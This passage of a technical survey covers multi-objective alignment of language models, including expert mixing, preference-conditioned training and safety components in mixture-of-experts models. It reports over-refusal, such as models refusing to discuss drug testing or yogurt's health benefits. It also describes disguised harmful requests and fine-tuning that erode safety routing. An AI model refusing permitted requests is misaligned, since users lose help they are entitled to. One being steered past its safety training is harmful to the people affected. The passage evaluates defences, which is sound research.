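Li and colleagues write that PAD was slightly better in the three tests HoE lost. But on HelpSteer2, all seven competing methods combined helpfulness with harmlessness better than HoE, which barely improved on the base model. Adding two more routers raised HoE's score only from 0.66 to 0.69. HoE therefore looks strongest on combinations that include humour, which matter less for safety.

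HoE took about 1.2 times as long to reply as a single model, compared with 3.1 times for Multi-Objective Decoding. Li and colleagues describe HoE as mostly training-free, which is true only if suitable single-objective models already exist. Training the routers took 6.4 hours on four graphics processors, but training three single-objective models from scratch would add 126 hours. A developer can add an objective by extending a preference such as (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), without retraining the existing adapters.

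### Why the preference makes a poor set of mixing weights

Kong and colleagues measured how much weighted reward a system loses by using the preference vector as its mixing weights. For each prompt, they tried many mixtures of frozen experts and recorded the one with the highest weighted reward under a given preference. They then compared the average reward of these best mixtures with the average reward from using the preference vector as the weights.

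On a summarisation task with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on two of the three objectives, the simple copy scored 0.600 and the best mixtures scored 0.749. Kong and colleagues describe this as losing up to 24.7% of attainable utility, but they calculated the percentage relative to the lower score. Relative to the attainable score, the loss is about 20%. By their measure, the largest gap was 19.3% for a general assistant and 13.1% for Beaver, a task that involves a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

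The best mixture varies from prompt to prompt, as the cake and bomb recipes illustrate. Even with all the weight on helpfulness, choosing the best mixture for each prompt beat the helpfulness expert by 6.4%. A router would probably gain less than the experiment suggests, because the mixtures were chosen after the replies had been scored.

### How Evolutionary Soups finds its routers

Evolutionary Soups, the system that Kong and colleagues introduced in August 2026, adapts the mixture to the prompt and to each layer of the network. It has one frozen adapter per objective. A small router computes the adapters' weights separately at every layer:

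$$o^{(\ell)} = F^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) + \sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)}\, \Delta_i^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the input to layer $\ell$'s feed-forward network $F^{(\ell)}$, $\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes, and $\lambda_i^{(\ell)}$ is its weight. All layers share one router, but its output varies because each layer gives it a different input. The router can set a weight to exactly zero, which switches off that adapter at that layer.

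Unlike the routers in HoE, this router has no particular preference to aim for. Kong and colleagues instead search for a whole set of routers that strike different balances, and the user's preference selects one of them. The search works as follows:

1. Start with 20 routers with random weights, or 40 if there are three objectives.
2. Create new routers by combining the weights of existing ones and adding small random changes.
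3. Score the replies of all the routers on 1,024 fresh prompts, keeping a separate score for each objective.
4. Discard every router that another one dominates.
5. From the rest, build the next population one router at a time, always adding the router that most increases the hypervolume.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 30 to 105 generations depending on the task.

Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible scores a set of routers covers. With two objectives, it is the area of all score pairs that at least one router matches or beats, counted from a low reference point, which Kong and colleagues set at (−0.1, −0.1). A router that scores (0.6, 0.6) covers a square with sides of 0.7, so its hypervolume is 0.49. Because the search never adds the objectives together, it can keep compromises like the (0.4, 0.4) policy that every weighted sum rejects.

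### What the theorems assume

Kong and colleagues support the design with three theorems. The first is that the router the system selects is at least as good for the user's preference as any other router in the set, which follows from choosing the highest-scoring one. The selected router is the best possible only if the search has found the entire true Pareto front.

According to the second theorem, some router that chooses weights at each layer achieves a result that is not dominated by any fixed mixture or any mixture that stays the same across layers. The proof assumes that each layer's internal representation contains everything needed to choose the best weights, and that those weights vary smoothly with that representation. It also lets the router be as large as necessary, while the actual router has a single hidden layer of 256 units. The theorem shows that such a router exists under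 these assumptions, but not that the search will find it.

The third theorem has two parts. The first limits how long a poor router can survive by luck. If its true score on some objective is at least $\delta$ below the competitive level, and scores run from 0 to 1, the chance that it survives $T$ generations is at most $\rho^T$, where

$$\rho = 2e^{-2 \times 1024 \times \delta^2}$$

For a shortfall of 0.05, $\rho$ is about 0.012, so such a router is rarely kept by chance, even once. For shortfalls below about 0.018, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the limit rules nothing out. The proof also requires independent samples of prompts, but the search on the Beaver task went through its training data three times.

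Contrary to the second part, the hypervolume on a given set of prompts can fall from one generation to the next. Suppose the population has room for two routers, which score (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) and have a combined hypervolume of 0.72. A new router scores (0.6, 0.6). Alone it covers 0.49, more than the 0.44 that each of the others covers, so the search adds it first. That leaves room for only one of the old routers, and the new pair's hypervolume is 0.65. This example contradicts a claim the proof relies on, that adding routers one at a time finds the best set when there are at most three objectives. Each selection is still guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume, and the losses may be small with 20 or 40 routers.

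### Results and single runs

Kong and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B and averaged the results over 11 preferences for Beaver and 21 for the other two tasks. The first three columns of scores show the mean weighted sum of rewards, where higher is better. The last three show the mean largest weighted shortfall, where lower is better.

| Method | Sum, Beaver | Sum, Summary | Sum, Assistant | Shortfall, Beaver | Shortfall, Summary | Shortfall, Assistant |
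|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| A separate model for each preference | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.165 |

Evolutionary Soups did best among the methods that accept a preference at run time, on both measures and all three tasks. The separately trained models had a higher mean weighted sum only on the assistant task. Kong and colleagues treat those models as an upper limit and describe the remaining gap as a tradeoff for being able to adjust the balance without retraining.

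The separate models are a doubtful upper limit, because some of their training runs seem to have gone wrong. On Beaver, the model trained only for safety scored 0.65, while the safety expert that Rewarded Soups uses, which had the same objective, scored 0.96. Kong and colleagues ran Evolutionary Soups and Rewarded Soups with three random seeds but everything else only once, so the variation in the other scores is unknown. HoE's place below Rewarded Soups in the weighted sums is therefore also uncertain, and it contradicts what Li and colleagues found.

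Evolutionary Soups was weaker at extreme preferences. When all the weight was on one of the assistant's objectives, the selected router scored 0.89, while the matching expert alone scored 0.95. The search had apparently kept no router that used only that expert.

Its tests of individual design choices, all on Beaver, give mixed support for routing at each layer. Using one set of weights for every layer lowered the mean weighted sum from 0.776 to 0.750 on LLaMA-2-7B, but made almost no difference on Qwen2-7B (0.804 against 0.806). The search also takes a lot of compute. It took 350 GPU hours for the three tasks, on top of 152 to train the experts, although training a separate model for each preference took about 944.

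### What frozen experts rule out

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that frozen experts limit what any mixture can achieve. Suppose that at some layer one adapter adds (1, 0, 0) to the internal representation and another adds (0, 1, 0). A router can blend the two in any proportion, but no blend changes the third number. If a good compromise requires changing that number, no choice of weights at that layer will produce it. In a real network, a change at one layer can affect later layers in complicated ways, but a router can still only reuse what the experts have learned, and two experts trained separately may never have learned to write a careful partial answer.

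One remedy is to train the experts so that they are easier to combine. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes many failed merges to experts that diverged during separate training. Its method trains each expert on a mixture of data weighted towards one objective, and it produced the best average results on two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. The experiments covered only training on example replies, not reinforcement learning. The drawback is that each expert has a mixed objective, so a poor score can no longer be traced to a single cause.

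### One model trained for every preference

The method that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 uses a single model instead of separate experts. Each prompt begins with a preference, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply is the sum of its harmlessness and helpfulness scores, weighted by those percentages, so the model trains directly on intermediate preferences.

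Choosing which preferences to train on is difficult. If training maximises the average score over all preferences, the model can do poorly on a small group of hard ones. Suppose 10% of preferences are hard. A model that scores 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.1 on the hard ones averages 0.82, while a model that scores 0.8 and 0.2 averages 0.74. Training on the average would favour the first model, although it scores half as high on the hard preferences.

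Lee and colleagues change the mix of preferences during training. In each round, they sample eight preferences, score the model's replies and make low-scoring preferences more likely to be sampled. They then update the model on 64 prompts with preferences drawn from the new distribution. However, a low score doesn't always mean that more training would help, since some preferences may be hard for any model to satisfy.

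The evaluation used five random seeds. The comparison included Bone Soups, which merges experts that each have a 70% weight on one objective and 30% on the other, and Panacea, a single model that receives the preference through its adapter. The table gives each method's hypervolume and its score at the preference where it performed worst. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst preference, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst preference, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, summaries |
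|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Lee and colleagues | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 |

The single model was clearly ahead on both assistant tasks and needed the least training time. It nearly tied with Bone Soups on summaries, where the two objectives, quality and faithfulness, conflict much less and leave fewer trade-offs to learn. Bone Soups beat Rewarded Soups on every measure in the table, which fits the idea that experts trained on mixed objectives combine better than experts trained on a single objective.

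Two further tests suggest that the model learned to follow preferences in general. It stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues scored its replies with reward models not used in training. By changing only the prompt, they could also get a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour against helpfulness, and its range was four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

This approach uses a weighted sum as its reward, so training does not favour a compromise like (0.4, 0.4) if another option scores higher under every weighting. Lee and colleagues did not test HoE or Evolutionary Soups, so there is no direct comparison with the best mixtures of frozen experts. Because the approach uses a single model, it also has no separate harmlessness component that a developer could inspect or replace.

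*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) improves this kind of training by encouraging a single model to give more clearly different replies under different preferences.

### Adapters that learn to be mixed

LambdaMix, a system from November 2026, keeps one adapter per objective but trains them together. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) draw a preference vector, mix the adapters in those proportions and have the mixed model write several replies to a prompt. They score every reply on every objective, then rescale each objective's scores across the replies so that differences in reward scale matter less. They use the weighted total to update the adapters. Training starts near equal weights and gradually moves to more extreme preferences.

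On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix achieved a hypervolume of 0.87 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.78 for the best competing method, which stated the preference in the prompt. Changing the preference moved LambdaMix's helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points, but the prompt-based method's by only 0.30. That method predates Lee and colleagues', so the result doesn't show that adapters are better than prompts in general. Karouzos and Aletras also tested an adapted version of HoE, which had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B but not on the three Qwen models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

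LambdaMix shows that a system can keep separate adapters and still optimise how they work together. But each adapter learns from all the objectives whenever it is part of the mixture, so a developer can't treat the harmlessness adapter as a self-contained safety component, or expect a replacement trained elsewhere to work with the other adapters.

The evidence so far favours training on the combinations that users will request. Frozen experts make more sense when good single-objective models already exist, or when a developer has to replace one objective without retraining the rest.

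### Who should set the balance

A control that can raise safety can also lower it, and the person who gains from a less cautious answer is often not the person it could harm. This is a reason not to leave the weight on harmlessness entirely to users. Humour, length and level of detail mostly affect the person asking, so users can reasonably set those themselves.

Fixing harmlessness at its maximum is also a poor solution, because it can make a model refuse harmless requests. At its most cautious setting, Evolutionary Soups refused to answer "Do you know much about drug testing?" A language model judge rated the replies at all three settings fully harmless, but its helpfulness rating fell from 0.88 at the balanced setting to 0.10 at the most cautious one. Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward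 model used in training gave refusals high scores.

The developer can sensibly set a range for harmlessness and let the company deploying the model choose a point within it. A medical service could then allow franker answers about drugs than a homework app. The developer also has to keep users from changing the setting. In a system that mixes experts, the developer can keep the preference vector on its own server. If a model takes its preference from the prompt, the developer has to train it to ignore percentages written by the user or filter them out.

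The range should apply to measured safety rather than to the weight, since the same weight can produce different behaviour in different systems. Evolutionary Soups makes this easier because it offers at most 40 routers, so a developer can test each one and delete those that fall below a safety standard before any user makes a choice. HoE and LambdaMix allow mixtures that vary continuously, so a developer can test only a sample of them. Testing every router still covers only prompts like those in the test, and Kong and colleagues advise testing the selected routers again before using them in a new domain.

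## Keeping a safety component active on every input

In a sparse mixture of experts, a harmful request gets a safe reply only if the router sends it to experts that have learned to respond safely. Otherwise, those experts never run, however well they did in their own tests. This problem can arise from misrouting among helpful, harmless and honest experts, but it also affects ordinary sparse language models, whose developers never assigned safety to particular experts. Some attacks exploit this weakness.

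Fine-tuning can cause the same failure by accident. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a router's handling of harmful requests drifts during fine-tuning, using the KL divergence between its original probabilities for the experts and its later ones. For example, a change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 is a drift of 0.33. Drift grew even when the training data was harmless, and unsafe replies became more common as drift increased.

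Kim and colleagues address this by periodically interrupting fine-tuning to pull the router back towards its original probabilities on 100 harmful requests. When they fine-tuned the model OLMoE to summarise conversations, using data that included some harmful examples, it gave unsafe replies to 62% of harmful test requests without this step and 5% with it. The step lowered the summarisation score only from 49.3 to 48.9. The method preserves the original routing, so it helps only if that routing sent harmful requests to safe experts.

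### Safety experts that depend on a router

Dedicated safety experts still depend on the router. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, found the layers whose internal activity best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and copied each layer's feed-forward network to make safety experts. They trained the copies on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe replies. Then they froze all the experts and trained the router to prefer the copies for harmful prompts and the original network for harmless ones. A "safety temperature" setting lets a developer shift the router towards the safety experts on every prompt without retraining.

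At the middle setting, the share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests rose from 65% to 91% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B. The measure was lenient, since a reply counted as safe unless the judge gave it the worst of five ratings. More than a quarter of Qwen's replies still got that rating, although the router was trained for this task. The results don't show whether the router missed those requests or the safety experts handled them badly. Qwen's score for answering harmless prompts that look dangerous also fell from 96.4 to 82.0, while Llama's hardly changed.

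### Safety training in the shared experts

Many recent sparse models have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of routing. In *SEAL* (September 2026), Meng, Hindriks and colleagues apply safety training to these experts. They attach a rank-64 LoRA adapter to each of the three weight matrices in every shared expert and freeze everything else, including the router and the routed experts. They train the adapters by direct preference optimisation on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe replies.

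If $\Delta_s(x)$ is the change that the adapters make to the output of shared expert $s$, each layer computes

$$y = \sum_{s} \big(E_s(x) + \Delta_s(x)\big) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The router affects only the second sum, through the experts it selects for $\mathcal{T}(x)$ and their weights $g_i(x)$, so it cannot remove $\Delta_s(x)$ from the first sum.

The adapters are small, making up 0.25% of the parameters in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.06% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose shared experts are much narrower. In Qwen1.5-MoE, each adapter has 64 × (2,048 + 5,632) = 491,520 parameters, and there are three in each of 24 layers, for a total of 35.4 million. Merging the adapters into the model's weights avoids any extra computation when the model runs.

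The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, before and after SEAL. The last column is the average score on five general tests.

| Model | Direct requests | Disguised requests | After training on harmful examples | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
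| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

SEAL helped in every case, but much more with direct requests than with disguised ones. A variant called SEAL++, which discourages changes to neurons already involved in safety, had similar results but the largest drop in capability, 1.4 points on GLM.

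The average capability score slightly understates the decline on some models because it includes TruthfulQA, on which every model improved. On the other four tests, Qwen1.5's scores fell by an average of 1.2 points. More importantly, Meng and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Their adapters run on every input, including requests for cake recipes, so a developer would need to know how often the models now refuse harmless requests.

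A comparison on Qwen1.5 supports placing the adapters on the shared experts. When Meng and colleagues instead trained three routed experts, using about as many new parameters as the shared-expert adapters, the model still complied with 22.2% of direct harmful requests. Training ten routed experts, with four to five times as many parameters, lowered this to 18.8%, while SEAL++ lowered it to 13.1%. The routed experts received a weaker training signal, which may explain the difference.

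### When the shared expert is outweighed

A component that always runs doesn't necessarily control the result. Suppose positive numbers push a layer's output towards refusal and negative numbers push it away. If the shared expert, which runs on every input, contributes 2 and the routed experts contribute −3, the total is −1, away from refusal. The router can't turn off the shared expert, but it can select routed experts that outweigh it.

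The results for Qwen3.5 show that this is a practical concern. When Meng and colleagues disabled some safety-related neurons in its routed experts, the original model complied with 5.9% of direct requests and 38.2% of disguised ones, while the SEAL version complied with 13.2% and 49.1%. The model's shared expert may be too small to compensate for damage elsewhere, since its inner layer has only 512 units, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5. But its size doesn't explain why SEAL increased compliance. Meng and colleagues suggest that the adapters changed the routing. The router's weights were frozen, but the adapters alter the inputs to routers in later layers, which can change the experts those routers select.

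Safety training for both shared and routed experts gave the strongest result against direct requests. When both kinds of expert in Qwen1.5 were damaged, the model complied with 25.9% of direct requests if only three routed experts had been trained, 16.6% if only the shared experts had, and 4.8% if both had. Meng and colleagues present the 4.8% as the result of combining SEAL with a router-level defence, but the experiment trained routed experts rather than protecting the router itself, and they leave tests of such combinations to future work. On the undamaged model, adding the routed experts to the safety training raised compliance with disguised requests from 56.5% to 61.8%.

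### Repairing the routed experts

Models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, need their routed experts to be safe. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) argues that ordinary safety tuning may not achieve this. Such tuning adjusts the router and the experts together, and the loss falls whether a faulty expert improves or the router stops using it. In the second case, the model scores well on safety tests, but another prompt can still activate the faulty expert.

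To test this, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used for disguised harmful requests. They then forced the tuned models to use the same experts while reading those requests. They ran the same test on their own method, RASA. The table gives the percentage of harmless replies for three types of disguise.

| Disguise | Original model | Ordinary tuning | Ordinary tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
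|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| C | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Ordinary tuning had partly repaired the experts, since the tuned model still scored higher than the original model when the old routing was restored. But much of its apparent safety depended on the new routing. The comparison with RASA is uneven because RASA deliberately keeps the routing close to the original. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary tuning had moved the routing five to nine times as far as RASA had, so restoring the old routing disturbed the ordinarily tuned model much more.

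RASA works in rounds:

1. Pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers.
2. For each expert, subtract how often it runs on the plain versions from how often it runs on the disguised ones. An expert that runs on 10% of the plain requests and 30% of the disguised ones scores 0.2.
3. Freeze the router and train only the highest-scoring experts to refuse the disguised requests.
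4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat each disguised request like its plain version.

Two further tests give better evidence that the selected experts matter. When Liang and colleagues put the old weights back into those experts, the share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised its share of harmless replies from 10% to 74%.

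RASA selects experts less precisely than its description suggests. Liang and colleagues write that it repairs 10–15% of the experts in each layer. But their counts for OLMoE show that it selected between 234 and 265 experts over all of training, and that 86–96% of these were in the first four layers, which contain only 256 experts. RASA therefore retrained most of the experts in those layers and none in the last ten. Training randomly chosen experts also stopped the disguises used in training, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 22 to 72 percentage points, so choosing the right experts seems to matter mainly for avoiding over-refusal.

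After RASA training on all three disguises, 98–100% of OLMoE's replies and 100% of Qwen3-30B's were harmless. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 17% to 24% on OLMoE and from 5% to 24% on Qwen, whereas ordinary tuning raised them to at least 50%. Kim and colleagues' routing method barely improved harmlessness in this comparison, which makes sense because it preserves routes to experts that were already faulty.

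The repair covers only failures the developer has found. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen on a single disguise, the model resisted that disguise completely but gave harmless replies to only 0–50% of requests using the other two. Against adaptive attacks spread over a conversation, a conversational version of RASA achieved a harmless-reply rate of only 45–55% on OLMoE. RASA also produces no separate safety component, since the repaired experts still serve other functions.

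### Correcting the finished reply

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and check its replies. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (September 2026) does this with a classifier and six correcting adapters, all built on the same Granite 3.3 model that writes the reply. The classifier, which is also an adapter, assigns the finished reply to one of seven classes: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence, general harm or no harm. For the first six classes, the matching adapter rewrites the reply. If the classifier finds no harm, the user gets the original.

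The adapters take effect only after a marker in the text, so the system can reuse the base model's stored calculations for everything before the marker. With ordinary LoRA adapters, it would have to process the whole conversation again for the classifier and once more for the corrector. Reusing the calculations keeps the delay before a correction starts roughly constant as the conversation gets longer. However, the system still has to write a second reply, and users can't safely see the first one until the check is finished.

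The classifier scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines how many of its labels are right with how many true cases it finds. Another model, Granite Guardian, supplied the reference labels, so the score measures agreement with that model. The experiments don't directly measure the effect of a wrong classification, but they include results for each adapter without the classifier. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the corrected reply to the harmful original, averaged over the six types of harm for the 2-billion-parameter version.

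| Test set | Matching adapter, no classifier | Classifier chooses the adapter | Base model without adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 96.3 | 85.2 | 95.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 98.7 | 91.3 | 98.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 98.7 | 96.7 | 99.3 |

Adding the classifier lowered scores by 2 to 11 points. Wrong classifications are the likely cause, though other differences between the set-ups may account for some of the difference. The largest drop was for sexual content on BeaverTails, from 88% to 56%, although a second judge's scores improved there. The untuned base model scored higher than the routed system on all three test sets, so the specialised adapters have not yet been shown to improve quality.

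Some misclassifications are more serious than others. A reply that encourages robbery might still improve if the violence adapter rewrites it, but if the classifier labels it "no harm", the user gets it unchanged. An overall F1 score doesn't distinguish these errors, and a developer would most want to know how often the classifier labels harmful replies "no harm". The system also handles only one type of harm per reply, so if an answer contains both a slur and a plan for fraud, it corrects only one of them.

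The results on compatibility are more encouraging. Adapters trained separately and then frozen did about as well as adapters trained jointly with the classifier, and sometimes better. Only one adapter works on each reply, and it receives finished text, so its output never has to be combined with another adapter's.

### One safety adapter for many fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, and each round can weaken its safety. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, June 2026) builds a safety adapter once and attaches it to each new version. The adapter has no router, and its changes to the weights apply to every input.

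One method starts with a safe model and a copy whose safety has been slightly damaged. It adds an adapter to each layer of the damaged copy and trains the adapters to reproduce the safe model's behaviour on harmful prompts, with some harmless data to protect the copy's other abilities. It then keeps only the adapters in layers that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Keeping the adapters in 70% of the layers worked best.

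For each fine-tuned model, the adapter's matrices stay frozen and only its strength in each layer changes:

$$\Delta W_\ell = \alpha_\ell\, B_\ell A_\ell$$

The multiplier $\alpha_\ell$ starts at 1 and is then adjusted using a small set of safety examples from the new model's area. A model with 28 layers would need about 20 new numbers. Penalties keep each multiplier near 1 unless the examples support changing it.

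Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average rate of successful attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Average accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%, but this includes an unexplained gain of 5.9 points in one of the 20 cases. Without that gain, average accuracy would have fallen by about a quarter of a point.

Recalibration made little difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on BeaverTails was 49.6% after fine-tuning, 36.0% with every multiplier left at 1 and 34.6% after recalibration. The unadjusted adapter therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement, although it had never trained with any of the four task updates. This is some of the best evidence that a separately trained safety component can work with components it wasn't trained with. However, the tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, comparing sentences and answering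 yes-or-no questions, which rarely conflict with safety. The adapter also fits only models with the same architecture, and the experiments don't measure over-refusal.

### Where to put the safety training

Shared experts are the best place to start in a sparse model that has them. The training takes little compute, the protection doesn't depend on detecting harmful requests, and the developer can remove or replace the adapters. A developer should first check that the shared experts are large enough to influence the output, and test for over-refusal after training. SafeGene's adapter offers similar advantages in models without experts, especially for a company that fine-tunes often.

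Repairing routed experts makes more sense when a model has no shared experts, or when tests have traced unsafe replies to particular experts. This method achieved the highest safety scores against known disguises, but the developer has to collect examples of each failure and repeat the repair as new failures appear.

Correcting finished replies suits organisations whose rules change. To cover a new category of harm, a company can train one adapter and briefly retrain the classifier, and its records will show which category triggered each correction. This approach also suits systems built from separate components, because only a check on the whole reply can detect when a helpfulness component and an honesty component each contribute something acceptable but the combination is dangerous.

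These methods can work together. If safety training leaves 10% of replies to harmful requests unsafe and a classifier misses 20% of unsafe replies, 2% of the replies will be both unsafe and undetected. This assumes the classifier does as well on these replies as on other unsafe ones. The replies that are still unsafe after safety training are probably the ones whose harm is hardest to recognise, so the true figure would be higher.

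## Testing whether the components remain compatible

A safety component that runs on every input can still be outweighed by the rest of the system, so its own test scores don't show how safe the whole system is. Developers have to test the combination, and before that they have to decide what they mean by compatible. The word covers at least three properties:

- Internal fit: each component can make use of the signals that the others produce.
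- Retention: the objectives that the components met alone still hold in the combined system.
- Conflict handling: the system gives acceptable replies when a prompt sets the objectives against each other.

Components are compatible in the strict sense if the combined system retains what each was trained to do. A poor fit between components is one possible cause of poor retention. Good retention doesn't show how the system handles conflicts between objectives, because tests of each objective separately may not include any conflicts.

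### A test in five steps

A developer could check all this in the following order:

1. Score each component alone on every objective, including those outside its own training.
2. Score the combined system on the same tests and record each objective separately.
3. Remove one component at a time, or replace it with another version, and repeat the tests.
4. Test prompts on which the objectives conflict, and prompts unlike any in the training data.
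5. Train one model jointly on all the objectives at the same total cost, and run every test on it too.

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and the developer requires at least 75 on each objective.

| System | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Helpfulness component alone | 85 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Harmlessness component alone | 45 | 90 | 54 | 63 |
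| Honesty component alone | 53 | 43 | 90 | 62 |
| All three components | 84 | 56 | 88 | 76 |
| Without the helpfulness component | 52 | 58 | 88 | 66 |
| Without the harmlessness component | 85 | 40 | 88 | 71 |
| Without the honesty component | 82 | 83 | 54 | 73 |
| One jointly trained model | 79 | 78 | 77 | 78 |

Each component passes its own test. The full system keeps 97% of the gain in helpfulness and 95% of the gain in honesty, but only 15% of the gain in harmlessness (6 of 40 points, for a score of 56). A developer who looked only at the average score would accept the system, because its average is higher than that of any smaller combination.

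Removing components one at a time helps locate the fault. Removing the honesty component raises harmlessness to 83, while removing the helpfulness component raises it only to 58. Perhaps the honesty component learned that withholding information is dishonest, in which case the developer could retrain it on examples of open refusals and test again. This method can miss a fault with two sources, because if either of two components is enough to suppress refusals, removing just one changes nothing. Testing every subset would catch this, but the number of subsets doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten.

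The jointly trained model's average is only 2 points higher, but its weakest objective scores 77 instead of 56. A fair comparison also has to count any search for merging weights, any router training and the extra computation for each reply that the separate design needs.

In real merges, too, average accuracy can hide failures on individual tasks. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* merged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a different language task, by averaging them. The merged model lost a mean of about 17% of the fine-tuned versions' accuracy. The loss was less than 8% on five of the tasks but 75% on the worst, where accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. That task's questions had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

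A system can score well on every objective and still give many replies that fail at least one, because different replies can fail different objectives. If it meets each of three objectives on 90% of prompts, between 70% and 90% of its replies could meet all three. The developer therefore has to score each reply on every objective and count the replies that pass them all. For prompts where the objectives conflict, such as the question about mixing bleach and vinegar, someone also has to write down beforehand what an acceptable reply contains.

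*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which covers models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reports that merging models can make parts of a text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, July 2026) reports a real failure much like the one in the invented table. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a model with about a billion parameters. One copy learned to label medical prompts with one of four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training.

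They then merged the two copies with equal weights in four standard ways. SLERP averages along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops small changes and picks one direction when the copies changed a parameter in opposite directions. DARE-TIES first discards some changes at random, then does the same. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct harm labels | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
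|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Labelling model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All the merged models kept more than 90% of the refusal model's score, but none kept more than 17% of the labelling model's. Guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so many of their replies were probably not labels, and the low scores don't prove that the models had lost the ability to recognise harm. Even so, a system that relied on the labels, for instance to send serious cases to a human, would have stopped working.

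### Why size mattered when direction did not

The two task vectors hardly conflicted in direction. They were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer.

The lengths of the weight changes can also matter. Suppose that in a toy network with two weights, training on labels changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1) and training on refusals changes them by (0.4, 0.4). These vectors are at right angles, but they change the second weight in opposite directions.

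Averaging gives (0.25, 0.15), which contains half of each change. If both changes affect the same choice, the larger one can still determine the outcome. For example, if the labelling change favours writing a label by 1 point and the refusal change favours refusing by 4, halving them leaves 0.5 points for labelling and 2 for refusing, so the model refuses.

TIES damages the smaller change more. Where two changes have opposite signs, it keeps the larger and drops the other, which gives (0.25, 0.4). This preserves 81% of the refusal change, but the result measured along the direction of the labelling change is −75%, so the merge moves the network away from labelling. In the experiment, TIES kept the refusal vector's value in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

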